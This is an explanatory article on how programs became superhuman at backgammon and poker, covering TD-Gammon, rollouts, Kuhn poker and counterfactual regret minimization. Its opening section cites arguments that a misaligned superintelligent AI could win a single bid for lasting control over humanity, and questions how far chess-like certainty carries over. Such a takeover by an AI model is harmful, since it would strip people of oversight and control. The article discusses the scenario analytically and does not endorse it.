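# Superhuman play in poker, backgammon and other games of chance and hidden information, and what it implies for single bids for dominance

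## What separates chess from poker, backgammon and other games of luck and hidden information?

Computer programs are now superhuman at chess, Go, backgammon, poker and the war game Stratego, meaning that they are stronger on average than the best human players. A top chess engine wins or draws practically every game it plays against a person. In backgammon and poker, dice and shuffled cards help decide each result, so a superhuman program regularly loses single games and hands, sometimes to much weaker players, and its superiority shows reliably only over many of them. This difference bears on a dispute about whether an AI far more capable than humanity, making one attempt to gain lasting control over everybody else, would be as sure of success as a chess engine is against an amateur.

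### The inference from chess

The case for answering yes starts from the fact that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. An onlooker of modest strength cannot guess Kasparov's next move but can predict with some confidence that he will win. Yudkowsky also describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city unfamiliar to Yudkowsky, who cannot predict the turns but expects to reach the airport. Both predictions rest on knowing what the other person wants and trusting their ability to get it.

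Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI alignment, adds a thought experiment. An observer assigns a probability to every move that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, might make in each position. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The observer's forecasts of the next move are the same for both players, but the forecasts of the result are very different. A very surprising move by Deep Blue is bad news for its opponent, because the program has probably found something good, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Confidence about the result must therefore rest on something other than forecasts of single moves.

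*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends an argument about chess to real-world events. A person who plays the engine Stockfish 17 cannot foresee its moves but can easily foresee that it will win. According to the page, the same holds for AIs that steer real events, whose actions become harder to predict as they get smarter, while their success in reaching their goals becomes easier to predict. *AI can win a conflict against us*, an introductory text from the site AISafety.info, makes the same comparison using Magnus Carlsen instead of the engine. It concludes that a sufficiently capable misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject, could win a fight for control.

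Arbital and AISafety.info both attach the condition that the contest must be complicated enough to leave room for surprisingly good play. Noughts and crosses is too simple, because a careful child can avoid losing to any opponent.

Poker meets that condition and still does not behave like chess. Brown and Sandholm, in *Libratus*, count 10¹⁶¹ decision points in the two-player version that researchers have studied most, while the usual estimate for chess is about 10⁴⁷ positions. Yet the best poker program can lose the next hand to a beginner. This can happen in games without cards too. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent for an online strategy game in which each player has incomplete information. The agent came first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder. Against the two strongest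 humans it won 189–67 and 32–18, losing 26 percent of its games to one and 36 percent to the other. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects much the same of war, where adversaries learn to be unpredictable.

Yudkowsky's original statement still holds, because he put it in terms of probability. For him, believing that Kasparov is the better player means placing more of one's probability on the outcome "Kasparov wins". The probability of winning is close to 1 for Stockfish against an amateur, but nowhere near 1 for a superhuman program in one hand of poker. For a struggle over the world, the probability depends on which game such a struggle is like, so we can't infer it from the chess example.

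### Chance and hidden information

Two separate properties set other games apart from chess. A game has a chance element if it contains events that no player controls, such as a roll of dice or the order of a shuffled deck. *OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper behind a widely used software library of games, treats chance as one more player, whose moves always follow fixed probabilities. A game has hidden information, or imperfect information, if some player cannot see something relevant to the decision at hand. In a perfect-information game everybody sees the whole position. A game can have either property without the other:

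| | No chance element | Chance element |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect information** | Chess, checkers, Go | Backgammon |
| **Imperfect information** | Stratego, Fog of War chess, rock-paper-scissors | Poker, bridge |

Backgammon is the game people most often misclassify. Neither player knows the next roll, but the players hide no information from each other. For that reason, some writers count it as a perfect-information game, as Plaat (2020) notes in *Learning to Play*.

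In Stratego, each player sets up an army with the ranks of the pieces facing away from the opponent, and learns what an enemy piece is only when two pieces meet. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) puts the number of possible piece configurations above 10³³. Fog of War chess uses ordinary chess pieces, but players see only the squares that their own pieces occupy or could move to. Rock-paper-scissors belongs in the same category because, as *OpenSpiel* explains, simultaneous choice is a form of hidden information. The game would be the same if one player wrote down a choice and laid the paper face down before the other did so, and the second player would then be choosing without seeing a move already made.

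Chance and hidden information make play difficult in different ways. For each legal move, a backgammon program can work out how good the position would be after each of the 36 equally likely rolls, then choose the move with the best average. It has no reason to hide its plan, because the plan is to play the best move and an opponent who knew that would gain nothing.

Hidden information undermines this procedure because, as Zhang and Sandholm (2025) point out in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, the right action in one situation can depend on what the same player would do in a very different one. For example, whether to bluff with a large bet on a worthless hand depends on how often the player also bets large on excellent hands, since the opponent sees the bet and not the cards. The amount of hidden information also varies widely between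 games. A player in two-handed poker who has seen only his own two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands. In Fog of War chess, Zhang and Sandholm find that about a million positions are often consistent with what one player has seen, and that the number can reach a billion and can jump from hundreds to millions and back within a few moves.

Luck is not the opposite of skill. According to Freethought Blogs' *Chess involves luck, and other propositions* (2019), games with more luck tend to put players in a wider variety of winning and losing positions, and players have to learn to play all of them well.

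### How poker and backgammon work

The poker discussed here is mostly no-limit Texas hold'em, often "heads-up" (between two players). Before each hand the players make forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, and they swap these roles from hand to hand. Each player gets two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Five shared cards are then dealt face up, first three together, then one, then another, with a round of betting after each stage. On each turn, a player may match the other's bet, raise it, or fold, which means giving up the hand and anything already bet. "No-limit" means that a player may bet everything in front of them. If nobody folds, the best five-card combination wins the pot.

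The share of hands a poker player wins is a poor measure of skill, because good players deliberately fold many hands while they have little money at stake. Average money won per hand is a better measure.

In backgammon each side moves fifteen pieces around a track of 24 points according to the roll of two dice, and the first to bring all of them home and off the board wins. An opponent who lands on a lone piece sends it back to the start. Serious players also use a doubling cube. Before rolling, a player may propose to double the stakes, and the opponent must accept or concede the game at the current stake. An opponent who accepts gains the sole right to double next.

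Players need to estimate their odds accurately to use the doubling cube well. If the stake is one point, a player who concedes when offered a double loses one point. A player who accepts plays for two points and, with probability *p* of winning, gains 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2 points on average, which is better than −1 whenever *p* is above one quarter. So, leaving aside later doubles and the extra points for a crushing win, a player with a 30 percent chance of winning should accept, even though he will probably lose the game. Tournament players usually play a match, which is won by the first player to reach a set number of points, such as seven. A match involves more decisions than a single game, which gives the stronger player more opportunities to use his skill.

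### Edge and scatter

Suppose Anna and another player bet a dollar on each toss of a bent coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time, and Anna always bets on heads. Her edge, or average gain per toss, is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 dollars. She still has a 45 percent chance of losing the next toss.

The standard deviation measures how widely single results scatter around their average. Anna always wins or loses one dollar on a toss, so here it is almost exactly one dollar, ten times her edge. The average of many tosses scatters less, and the standard error measures its uncertainty. For *n* independent results, the standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of *n*. After 100 tosses it is ten cents, as large as the edge itself, and Anna will be behind in about 13 out of every 100 such sessions. After 10,000 tosses it is one cent, so her edge is ten standard errors above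 zero and the chance that she is behind is negligible. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tosses.

Poker researchers measure an edge in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. In 2017, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus beat four leading professionals by 147 mbb over 120,000 hands. With a big blind of $100, it won an average of $14.70 a hand, and each player had $20,000 to bet. A player who folds every hand heads-up loses 500 mbb as small blind and 1,000 as big blind, or 750 on average.

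Players of chess and similar games are commonly rated on the Elo scale. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as one half, is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). This is 76 percent for a gap of 200 points and 91 percent for a gap of 400. A club player rated 1,600 can expect to score one point in 100,000 games against an engine rated 3,600, though the formula is crude for gaps that large. Chess also produces upsets when the players are close in strength, because players make errors and their form varies, but upsets almost disappear when an amateur plays an engine.

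### Matching pennies

The last group of terms comes from game theory, and a small game called matching pennies illustrates them all. Two players each cover a coin with a hand, heads or tails up, and then uncover the coins together. If the faces match, the first player (the matcher) wins a dollar from the second. Otherwise, the second wins a dollar from the first. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Heads-up (two-player) poker is also zero-sum. Plaat lists poker as non-zero-sum, but he is describing the game with three or more players, where two can profit together at another's expense.

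Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability *p* and the opponent with probability *q*. The matcher's average gain is then (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) dollars. If the matcher always shows heads, an opponent who notices will always show tails and win every time. Any other fixed habit also loses once the opponent has learned it. But if *p* is one half, the first bracket is zero, so the average gain is zero whatever the opponent does. A mixed strategy is a plan like this one, which picks among actions at random with set probabilities.

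When both players in matching pennies choose heads half the time, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so their pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. *OpenSpiel* explains that theorists often regard equilibrium play as optimal in two-player zero-sum games because it secures the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. This guaranteed result is called the value of the game, and in matching pennies it is zero.

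Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this. It is the most that an opponent who knew the strategy's probabilities, but could not see the covered coin, could win against it on average. If the matcher shows heads 60 percent of the time, the opponent's best reply is to show tails every time, and the formula gives 0.2 × (−1), an average loss of 20 cents a game for the matcher. The half-and-half strategy has an exploitability of zero.

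In matching pennies, a player who follows the perfect strategy, letting a fair coin toss choose heads or tails, still loses half his games on average, whether his opponent is a genius or a fool who shows heads every time. He could win more against the fool by always matching heads, but then he would be predictable too. The same strategy gives a weaker player an even chance against any opponent, however intelligent, that cannot see or influence the toss.

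Poker rewards skill more than this, for two reasons. Many mistakes in poker, such as folding an unbeatable hand, lose money to an equilibrium strategy even when the opponent doesn't try to exploit them. And the weaker player can't avoid losing by tossing a coin, because the right probabilities change with the cards, the bets and the history of the hand. Nobody can work them out at the table for all 10¹⁶¹ decision points. A program that comes closer to them than a professional does will slowly win the professional's money, though it will lose many hands along the way.

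## How did backgammon programs overtake the best human players?

Backgammon was the first board or card game in which a computer program beat a reigning world champion. On 15 July 1979 in Monte Carlo, BKG 9.8, written by Hans Berliner at Carnegie Mellon University, won a seven-point match 7–1 against Luigi Villa of Italy, who had become world champion the day before. Berliner then analyzed the games and concluded that Villa was the better player. Programs overtook the best humans in the 1990s. Their match scores alone would not have shown this, and the evidence came mainly from a new way of grading single moves.

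### BKG 9.8 against Luigi Villa

BKG scored the position that each legal play of its roll would produce and chose the play with the highest score. It did not search further ahead. Two dice can produce 21 different rolls, ignoring order, and a player can play each in about 20 ways, so a single turn has more than 400 continuations. The score was a weighted sum of features of the position, such as how exposed the pieces were and who was ahead in the race to bring them home. Berliner at first used different weights for each phase of the game, and the program sometimes made bad moves to avoid crossing from one phase into another. In later versions the weights changed gradually with the position. Those versions solved 66 percent of a set of textbook problems, up from 45 percent.

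Berliner (1980), in *Computer Backgammon*, describes all five games of the match. BKG took an early lead in the first, doubled the stakes and won two points. In the second it doubled in an unsettled position, and Villa conceded a point, though the watching experts thought he should have played on. Berliner later checked the position and agreed, as Bishop (1979) reported in *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ*. In the third game BKG made a serious mistake by accepting Villa's double. Villa was on his way to winning when a run of bad rolls forced him to leave a lone piece exposed and, two rolls later, another. BKG missed the first, hit the second and won two more points. It conceded the fourth game when Villa doubled early, which gave Villa his only point.

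In the fifth game BKG accepted another double and fell behind in the race. Over the next twelve turns each, it rolled a total of 31 more steps than Villa. One side gets a surplus that large by chance only about 7 percent of the time. BKG still had only about a 20 percent chance of winning, but it rolled a double six, took its last four pieces off the board and won the match.

BKG had failed to find the best play in 8 of its 73 unforced moves. Berliner also gave the program the 80 unforced decisions that Villa had faced, and it chose Villa's move 51 times. Of its other 29 choices, he judged one clearly better than Villa's and seven clearly worse, and he did not feel strong enough as a player to judge the remaining 21. He told the *Pittsburgh Press* that to beat such a champion "you have to have luck on your side".

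The program's win should not have been very surprising. According to *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980), a good intermediate player would have about one chance in three of winning a seven-point match against a world-class opponent, and considerably less in a match to 25 points. Local bookmakers offered 3 to 2 against the program, odds at which a bettor breaks even if it wins 40 percent of the time. Paul Magriel, a former world champion who had helped improve the program, had put its chances at 35 to 40 percent. Villa may also have taken the program less seriously because the organisers had housed it in a comical robot that bumped into things.

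Bill Robertie, another former world champion, later gave a better measure of BKG's strength. He estimated that it would have lost an average of 0.3 to 0.4 points per game to world-class players, according to *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995). By the same measure, most commercial programs of the early 1990s lost well over one point per game.

### How TD-Gammon chose its moves

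Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, closed most of this gap with TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned the game by playing against itself. His previous program, Neurogammon, had learned from recorded expert games and reached a strong intermediate level.

TD-Gammon's network takes a description of the board as input. *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026), which revives Tesauro's method on modern hardware, gives the usual form of this description. Four numbers describe each player's pieces on each of the 24 points. Three of them record whether at least one, two or three pieces stand there, and the fourth covers any beyond three. A few more numbers describe the pieces off the board. From version 1.0 onwards, Tesauro added some features he designed himself, such as the strength of a blockade.

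These inputs feed a layer of "hidden" units, of which version 1.0 had 80. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The network combines the hidden units in the same way to produce four outputs, which estimate the probabilities of a normal win for White, a normal win for Black, a gammon for White and a gammon for Black. A gammon is a win that counts double because the loser has not yet taken any piece off the board. Multiplying each probability by the points won or lost and adding the results gives the position's equity, the average number of points a player can expect to win from it.

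To choose a move, the program applied the network to the position that each legal play would produce and picked the play with the highest equity. Versions 2.0 and later also looked at the opponent's possible replies. Tesauro did not train the network to use the doubling cube, so the program made those decisions by feeding its equity estimates into a formula from the 1970s.

### How it learned

At the start of training the weights are random, so the network's estimates are worthless. It improves by comparing each estimate with the next one. Good and bad rolls will move even a perfect forecaster's estimates up and down, but on average the movements cancel out. If the estimates that follow a certain kind of position tend to be higher than the estimate for the position itself, then the earlier estimate was too low. The name "temporal difference learning", the TD in TD-Gammon, refers to this difference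 between successive estimates. After each move the program changes its weights by the following rule, here for a single output:

*w*(*t*+1) − *w*(*t*) = α × [*Y*(*t*+1) − *Y*(*t*)] × Σ λ^(*t*−*k*) ∇*Y*(*k*), summed over *k* = 1, 2, …, *t*

*w* is the weights and *Y*(*t*) is the estimate at step *t*, so the term in square brackets is the change from one estimate to the next. The gradient ∇*Y*(*k*) measures how much the estimate for an earlier position *k* would rise if each weight rose slightly. Moving the weights along the gradient raises that estimate, and moving them the opposite way lowers it. The constant α is small so that no single game changes the network much.

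The remaining number, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and determines how far back a correction reaches. Suppose the estimate of White's chances rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and λ is 0.7. The rule then raises the estimate for the latest position at full strength, the one before it at 0.7 strength, and the one before that at 0.49. If λ is 0, the rule corrects only the latest position, and if λ is 1, it corrects all earlier ones equally. Strehl notes that Tesauro later found that 0 worked about as well as small positive values and took roughly half the computation per step.

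When a game ends, the actual result replaces the next estimate. This is the only point where outside information about who is winning enters the calculation. Estimates for positions near the end of the game can become accurate first, and they then serve as targets for estimates of earlier positions.

During training the network chose the moves for both sides. It began by moving at random, so its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with the usual 50 or 60 between humans. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed pieces, to avoid exposing its own and to occupy points with two or more pieces. After tens of thousands of games it had learned ideas that depend on context, for example that a blocking point is valuable early on but becomes a liability once the other pieces are home. A version with no hand-made features and only 40 hidden units matched Neurogammon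 after 200,000 games.

The dice helped this process by continually leading the network into new positions. In a game without chance, a program that trains against itself can get stuck in a narrow range of play and develop a terrible strategy that works only against itself. Strehl found little benefit in adding deliberate experimentation to the training, because the dice already provided enough variety. Dice also help bring even randomly played games to an end, so the network always gets a result to learn from. And they make the winning probability vary more smoothly, so that a small change in a backgammon position usually changes it only a little, whereas in chess moving one pawn can turn a theoretical win into a loss. Dice are not essential for learning by self-play, though, since DeepMind's program AlphaZero later mastered chess and Go that way.

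Tesauro was at first puzzled that the trained network could choose good moves, because its equity estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and the difference between a master's move and an ordinary one is often much smaller than that. The positions it compares are all one move away from the same starting point, so they are very similar, and so are the errors in their estimates. If two plays are worth 0.20 and 0.17 points and the network overrates both by 0.12, it still ranks them correctly.

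Errors do not cancel in this way when a player decides whether to accept a double, because accepting is right only if playing on is better than a fixed loss of one point. A network that overrates a position may therefore accept a double that it should decline. This suggests that TD-Gammon would be weaker with the cube than with the pieces, and its last match against a human included a cube decision that lost many points.

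### The scores against human experts

TD-Gammon played four well-known series against leading players. The details of versions and training come from Tesauro and from an encyclopedia entry, *TD Gammon*.

| Version | Games of self-play | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 | 0.4 |
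| 2.0 (1992) | 800,000 | Several top players | 38 | −7 | −0.18 | 0.5 |
| 2.1 (1993) | 1.5 million | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 | 0.5 |
| 3.1 (1998) | Over 6 million | Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 | 0.3 |

TD-Gammon lost all four. In 1993, Robertie trailed until the last of his 40 games, when he moved ahead. But TD-Gammon won a 25-point match against another expert, Neil Kazaross, in 1995.

The standard errors in the table are estimates based on modern data. Strehl had engines play each other ten million times, and the precision of his averages implies that single games with the doubling cube have a standard deviation of about three points. Over 40 or 50 games, luck therefore typically moves the average by almost half a point per game. None of the four results is as much as one standard error below zero, so each would be unsurprising for a program somewhat better or somewhat worse than its opponents.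 The program was improving, but the steady rise in its scores from −0.25 to −0.03 is not enough to establish that.

The cube makes the problem worse, because it lets one game outweigh dozens of others. Davis and Tesauro each analysed their 1998 match and concluded that the program may have played at a superhuman level apart from one terrible decision in the sixteenth game, when it redoubled to eight and gave away 0.9 points of equity and probably the match. In a far more extreme case, Strehl's program and an older engine kept redoubling in a position that neither could evaluate, until the stake reached 2²⁷, about 134 million points. That one game raised his program's average gain over ten million games from 0.027 points to about 13. He therefore capped each game at 128 points.

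### Rollouts

Experts learned much more about TD-Gammon's strength from rollouts than from scores. In a rollout, an analyst sets up the position after each candidate move and has a program play it to the end thousands of times, with different dice each time. The move with the best average result, or equity, counts as correct, and the difference between the averages shows how much a mistake loses. Chow uses rollouts to settle quiz questions in *Answers to Chow’s Checkerplay Challenge #3*. In the first problem, the best play has an equity of −0.109 and the runner-up −0.280, so a player who chooses the second gives up 0.171 points. The best play's equity has a margin of uncertainty of 0.010. The program needed about five minutes to roll out that play, whereas in 1995 the analysis of one decision usually took several hours.

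Each game in a match yields only one result, and dice affect that result. Rollouts let an analyst grade every decision separately and largely leave out the luck of the players' rolls.

By this measure, TD-Gammon had outplayed its opponents. According to *TD Gammon*, version 2.1 lost 0.163 points per game through its moves and 0.013 through its doubling decisions, while Robertie lost 0.188 and 0.081. The program's total advantage was therefore 0.09 points per game, or about four points over 40 games. The standard deviation of a 40-game total is about 19 points, so the program could easily lose by one point despite playing better. The gap was larger against Davis, who lost 0.183 points per game through his moves while the program lost 0.050. Doubling decisions were not a consistent weakness of the program, since version 2.1 handled them better than Robertie did.

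The grader is a fallible program, and its rollouts could be biased towards moves in its own style, but there is good evidence that this matters less than one would expect. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1996), Tesauro and Galperin took very weak networks, one about as good as a human beginner, and had them choose every move by rollout. Over several thousand games against a benchmark opponent, the resulting players performed about as well as TD-Gammon did without looking ahead. A rollout can be far more accurate than the program that carries it out, because an average over complete games depends much less on the program's evaluation of the starting position. In 1995 experts still considered rollouts by intermediate programs less reliable for doubling decisions than for moves.

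Human players also tested TD-Gammon's judgment in tournaments. For thirty years nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving one piece to a spot where the opponent could easily hit it, hoping to build a strong point there next turn. In 1992 Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout in which moving one of the two rearmost pieces came out better. A few players tried this, some did well, and by 1995 the old play had practically disappeared. Kit Woolsey, then one of the highest-rated players in the world, studied dozens of the program's games and wrote that its positional judgment was "far better than mine", though he still saw small technical weaknesses. Robertie thought version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans and would be the favourite in a long session because it never got tired or careless.

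By the time Tesauro published *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), TD-Gammon with a shallow search was stronger than the best human players, and at least two other neural-network programs also appeared superhuman.

### Engines today and the grading of human play

Serious players most often use eXtreme Gammon as a referee. It is a commercial program whose training method is not public. GNU Backgammon is the standard free alternative. Strehl counts at least four strong new engines in 2026 alone, among them Open Sage and HedgeHog. Most of the leading engines estimate equity as if there were no cube and then apply a correction formula, much as TD-Gammon did. Strehl's own engine, PureTD, learned through self-play to use the cube as well. He trained it in many stages over several months. A simpler method that he published with it reaches almost the same strength from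 scratch in about 250 million games, or 70 hours on one workstation.

Engines and humans now share a common scale, the Performance Rating that eXtreme Gammon calculates. It equals 500 times the total equity lost divided by the number of unforced decisions, so lower is better and a rating of 1 means an average loss of 0.002 points per decision (for a stake of one point). The Backgammon Masters Awarding Body, which gives titles to human players, requires a rating of 4 or lower for "Grand Master" and 2.5 or lower for "Super Grand Master". Only two living players hold the second title. Players generally regard anything below about 2 as superhuman. Strehl measured three engines on this scale:

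| Engine | No lookahead | One turn of lookahead | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Backgammon | 2.21 | 1.25 | 0.51 |
| Open Sage | 2.11 | 1.24 | 0.40 |
| PureTD | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

A human who barely qualifies for the highest title loses more than eight times as much per decision as the best of these three engines. Looking one turn ahead is enough to make any of the three superhuman.

Even top players make errors that they could hardly find without an engine. In 2022 Zdenek Zizka, one of the strongest players in the world, played a game against eXtreme Gammon every day until he made a mistake of more than 0.05 points. In one position he chose a play that, without the doubling cube, would have won more games and gammons than the alternative and lost fewer gammons. It was still an error of 0.067 points, because the alternative would have given him better opportunities to use the cube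 later.

Grading people by machine began with TD-Gammon. In 1994 Woolsey and Bagai published *Annotated Match*, which contains their own comments on a match they had played, alongside TD-Gammon's top three choices for every move. GNU Backgammon now annotates whole matches automatically and records each player's statistics, according to the GNU Project's *GNU Backgammon Manual V1.00.0*.

Such a grade measures agreement with a very strong engine, and nobody knows how far that engine is from perfect play. Strehl shows a position in which larger versions of PureTD hit an opposing piece. Rollouts by eXtreme Gammon estimate that this play loses at least 0.2 points, while rollouts by PureTD favour it by about 0.1. These disagreements don't much affect the comparison with humans, because the results of matches between engines support the ratings. In Strehl's matches, each point of difference in Performance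 Rating corresponded to roughly 0.06 points per game. If the same ratio holds against people, PureTD with two turns of lookahead would beat a player rated 2.5 by about 0.13 points per game, though the results of single games vary by about three points.

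## How do Libratus and Pluribus decide what to do?

The poker program Libratus plays against one opponent, and Pluribus, which the same two researchers presented in 2019, plays against five. Both programs work out what to do with every hand they might hold before they act on the one they have, because the value of a bluff depends on how the same player bets with strong hands. For the same reason, they can't choose their actions the way TD-Gammon or a chess engine does, by looking ahead to the positions a move could lead to and estimating how good each one is.

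### Bluffing with three cards

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced poker to a deck of three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Anna and Ben each put one chip in the pot and draw a card. Anna acts first and may bet one more chip or pass. If she bets, Ben must call (match the bet) or fold. If she passes, Ben may pass too, or he may bet, and then Anna must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner of each hand gains one or two chips from the loser.

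A player should never call with the 1, which cannot win, or fold the 3, which cannot lose. If Anna passes, Ben should bet the 3. A player with the 2 gains nothing by making the first bet, because an opponent with the 1 will fold and an opponent with the 3 will call. The hard decisions are how often to bluff by betting the 1 and how often to call with the 2.

Suppose Anna holds the 2 and has passed, and Ben bets. If she folds, she loses one chip, and if she calls, she wins or loses two. A backgammon player who is offered a double faces the same odds, so Anna should call if more than a quarter of Ben's bets are bluffs. If Ben bluffed less often than that, Anna would always fold, and he could profit by bluffing more. If he bluffed more often, she would always call, and his bluffs would lose money. He is as likely to hold the 1 as the 3, and he always bets with the 3. To make one bet in four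 a bluff, he should therefore bet a third of the time when he holds the 1.

Ben must also call often enough to stop Anna from profiting by bluffing herself. When she holds the 1, passing always loses one chip. If she bets and Ben has the 3, he calls and she loses two. If he has the 2, he calls with probability *c* and she loses two; otherwise he folds and she wins one. The two cases are equally likely, so her bluff earns −(1 + 3*c*)/2 chips on average. This equals −1, the same as passing, when *c* is one third.

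Anna should also bluff once for every three times she bets with the 3. Kuhn found that she can bet the 3 as often or as rarely as she likes, as long as she keeps this ratio and adjusts how often she calls with the 2. If she bets every 3, for example, she should bluff with a third of her 1s and call with two thirds of her 2s.

Against Ben's best strategy, Anna earns the same average from any plan that avoids the obvious mistakes, so a simple plan is enough to find the value of the game:

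- **With the 1** she passes and folds, and loses 1.
- **With the 2** she passes and folds to a bet. She loses 1 if Ben has the 3. If he has the 1, she loses 1 when he bluffs and wins 1 otherwise, which averages 1/3. Her average with the 2 is −1/3.
- **With the 3** she bets. She wins 1 if Ben has the 1, and an average of 4/3 if he has the 2, because he calls a third of the time. Her average with the 3 is 7/6.

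The mean of −1, −1/3 and 7/6 is −1/18, so Anna loses an average of one chip every 18 hands, even with perfect play. Kuhn thought this was probably because she has to take the initiative.

If Anna bluffs at the wrong rate and Ben notices, he can win much more. Suppose she bets every 3 and calls with two thirds of her 2s, as before, but never bluffs. Ben can then fold every 2 when she bets, and her average loss doubles to 1/9 of a chip. If she bluffs with every 1, he can call with every 2, and her average loss rises to 5/18. When she bluffs, she loses half a chip on average if Ben always folds the 2, and two chips if he always calls. To evaluate a bet with the 1 by looking ahead, a program would have to predict Ben's response, and his best response depends on what Anna does with the 3.

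### Regret matching

Full-sized poker is too large to solve with this kind of algebra, so Libratus and Pluribus learned their strategies through self-play, using a method based on a simple rule called regret matching. Regret here means how much better another action would have done than the one the player chose.

*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates the rule with rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a game. A player chooses rock, the opponent chooses paper, and the player loses a dollar. Paper would have drawn, which is one dollar better, and scissors would have won, which is two dollars better. The regrets for rock, paper and scissors are therefore 0, 1 and 2. Regret matching sets the next probabilities in proportion to these numbers, so the player now never chooses rock, chooses paper one third of the time and chooses scissors two thirds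 of the time.

Suppose the player's next choice is scissors and the opponent's is rock. The regrets from this game are 1, 2 and 0. Adding them to the earlier ones gives totals of 1, 3 and 2, so the probabilities become 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6. An action's total is negative if it would have done worse than the player's actual choices. The rule gives such an action a probability of zero. If no total is positive, the rule makes all actions equally likely.

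A person who knew this rule could calculate the same probabilities and exploit any bias in them. In self-play, both sides are copies of one program, so no outsider can exploit the lopsided strategies it uses along the way. The probabilities keep swinging, but their average over many games approaches one third each.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Regret matching in this form needs a running total for every complete plan, and each plan must specify an action for every situation that could arise. Even in Kuhn's game, Anna has 27 such plans and Ben has 64. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, which keeps separate totals for each decision instead.

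A decision here means everything that looks the same to the player who must act, such as "I hold the 2, I passed and my opponent bet". Game theorists call this an information set, and Kuhn's game has 12 of them. At each one, CFR updates its totals and probabilities with two formulas:

*R*(*I*, *a*) = Σ π(*I*) × [*v*(*I*, *a*) − *v*(*I*)], summed over all rounds of training so far

next probability of *a* = *R*⁺(*I*, *a*) / Σ *R*⁺(*I*, *b*), summed over all available actions *b*

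*I* is the information set and *a* is an action. *v*(*I*, *a*) is the player's average winnings if they always chose *a* at *I* and everything else stayed the same, and *v*(*I*) is their average winnings under the current probabilities. *R*⁺ is the total with negative values replaced by zero.

The regret is called "counterfactual" because of the weight π(*I*), which is the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would lead to this decision if the player did everything possible to get there. A situation that the opponent rarely allows therefore counts for little. The weight leaves out the player's own probabilities. If it included them, a line of play that the program had stopped using would have a weight of zero, and the program could never learn that the line had become good.

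Training on Kuhn's game starts with all actions equally likely. When Anna holds the 1, passing loses 1.25 chips on average, because she sometimes calls a bet she can't beat. Betting loses only 0.5, because Ben folds half the time, even with the 3. Her average across the two actions is −0.875, so her regret is +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for passing, and in the second round she bets every time she holds the 1. By then Ben has learned to call with the 2 and the 3. Anna's bluffs now lose two chips each, while passing would lose one, so her regret for passing rises by 1. Her total regrets are now 0.375 for betting and 0.625 for passing, so in the third round she bluffs 37.5 percent of the time. The chance of drawing the 1 is left out here because it multiplies all these regrets equally and doesn't affect the result.

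As in rock-paper-scissors, it is the average strategy that approaches equilibrium. Suppose that after many rounds Anna has won *u* chips per hand on average, so Ben has won −*u*, and that neither player's regret exceeds a small amount ε per hand. Then no fixed strategy would have earned Anna more than *u* + ε against what Ben actually did. A fixed strategy earns the same against Ben's changing strategies as it would against their average, so Anna's best reply to his average strategy earns at most *u* + ε. By the same reasoning, Ben's best reply to Anna's average strategy earns at most −*u* + ε, so her average strategy guarantees her at least *u* − ε. If both use their average strategies, Anna can therefore gain at most 2ε by switching to another, and so can Ben. The argument works only in two-player zero-sum games, because only then is one player's average gain exactly the other's loss.

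CFR makes ε small by reducing the regret at every information set. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) notes that the regret of the whole strategy is at most the sum of these separate regrets. The guaranteed error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, though in practice CFR converges much faster.

### The blueprint of Libratus

No-limit hold'em has far too many decision points for CFR to visit them all even once, so the first part of Libratus computed a strategy, called the blueprint, for a simplified version of the game. According to Brown and Sandholm, the simplification reduced the number of decision points from 10¹⁶¹ to 10¹². It did this mainly by leaving out most bet sizes, since a $101 bet calls for almost the same response as a $100 bet.

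Libratus also grouped similar hands, such as a king-high flush and a queen-high flush. On the last betting round, it sorted 2.4 billion combinations of cards into 1.25 million groups and used one strategy for each group. On the first two rounds, it treated every combination separately, because there are far fewer of them and it had to play those rounds directly from the blueprint.

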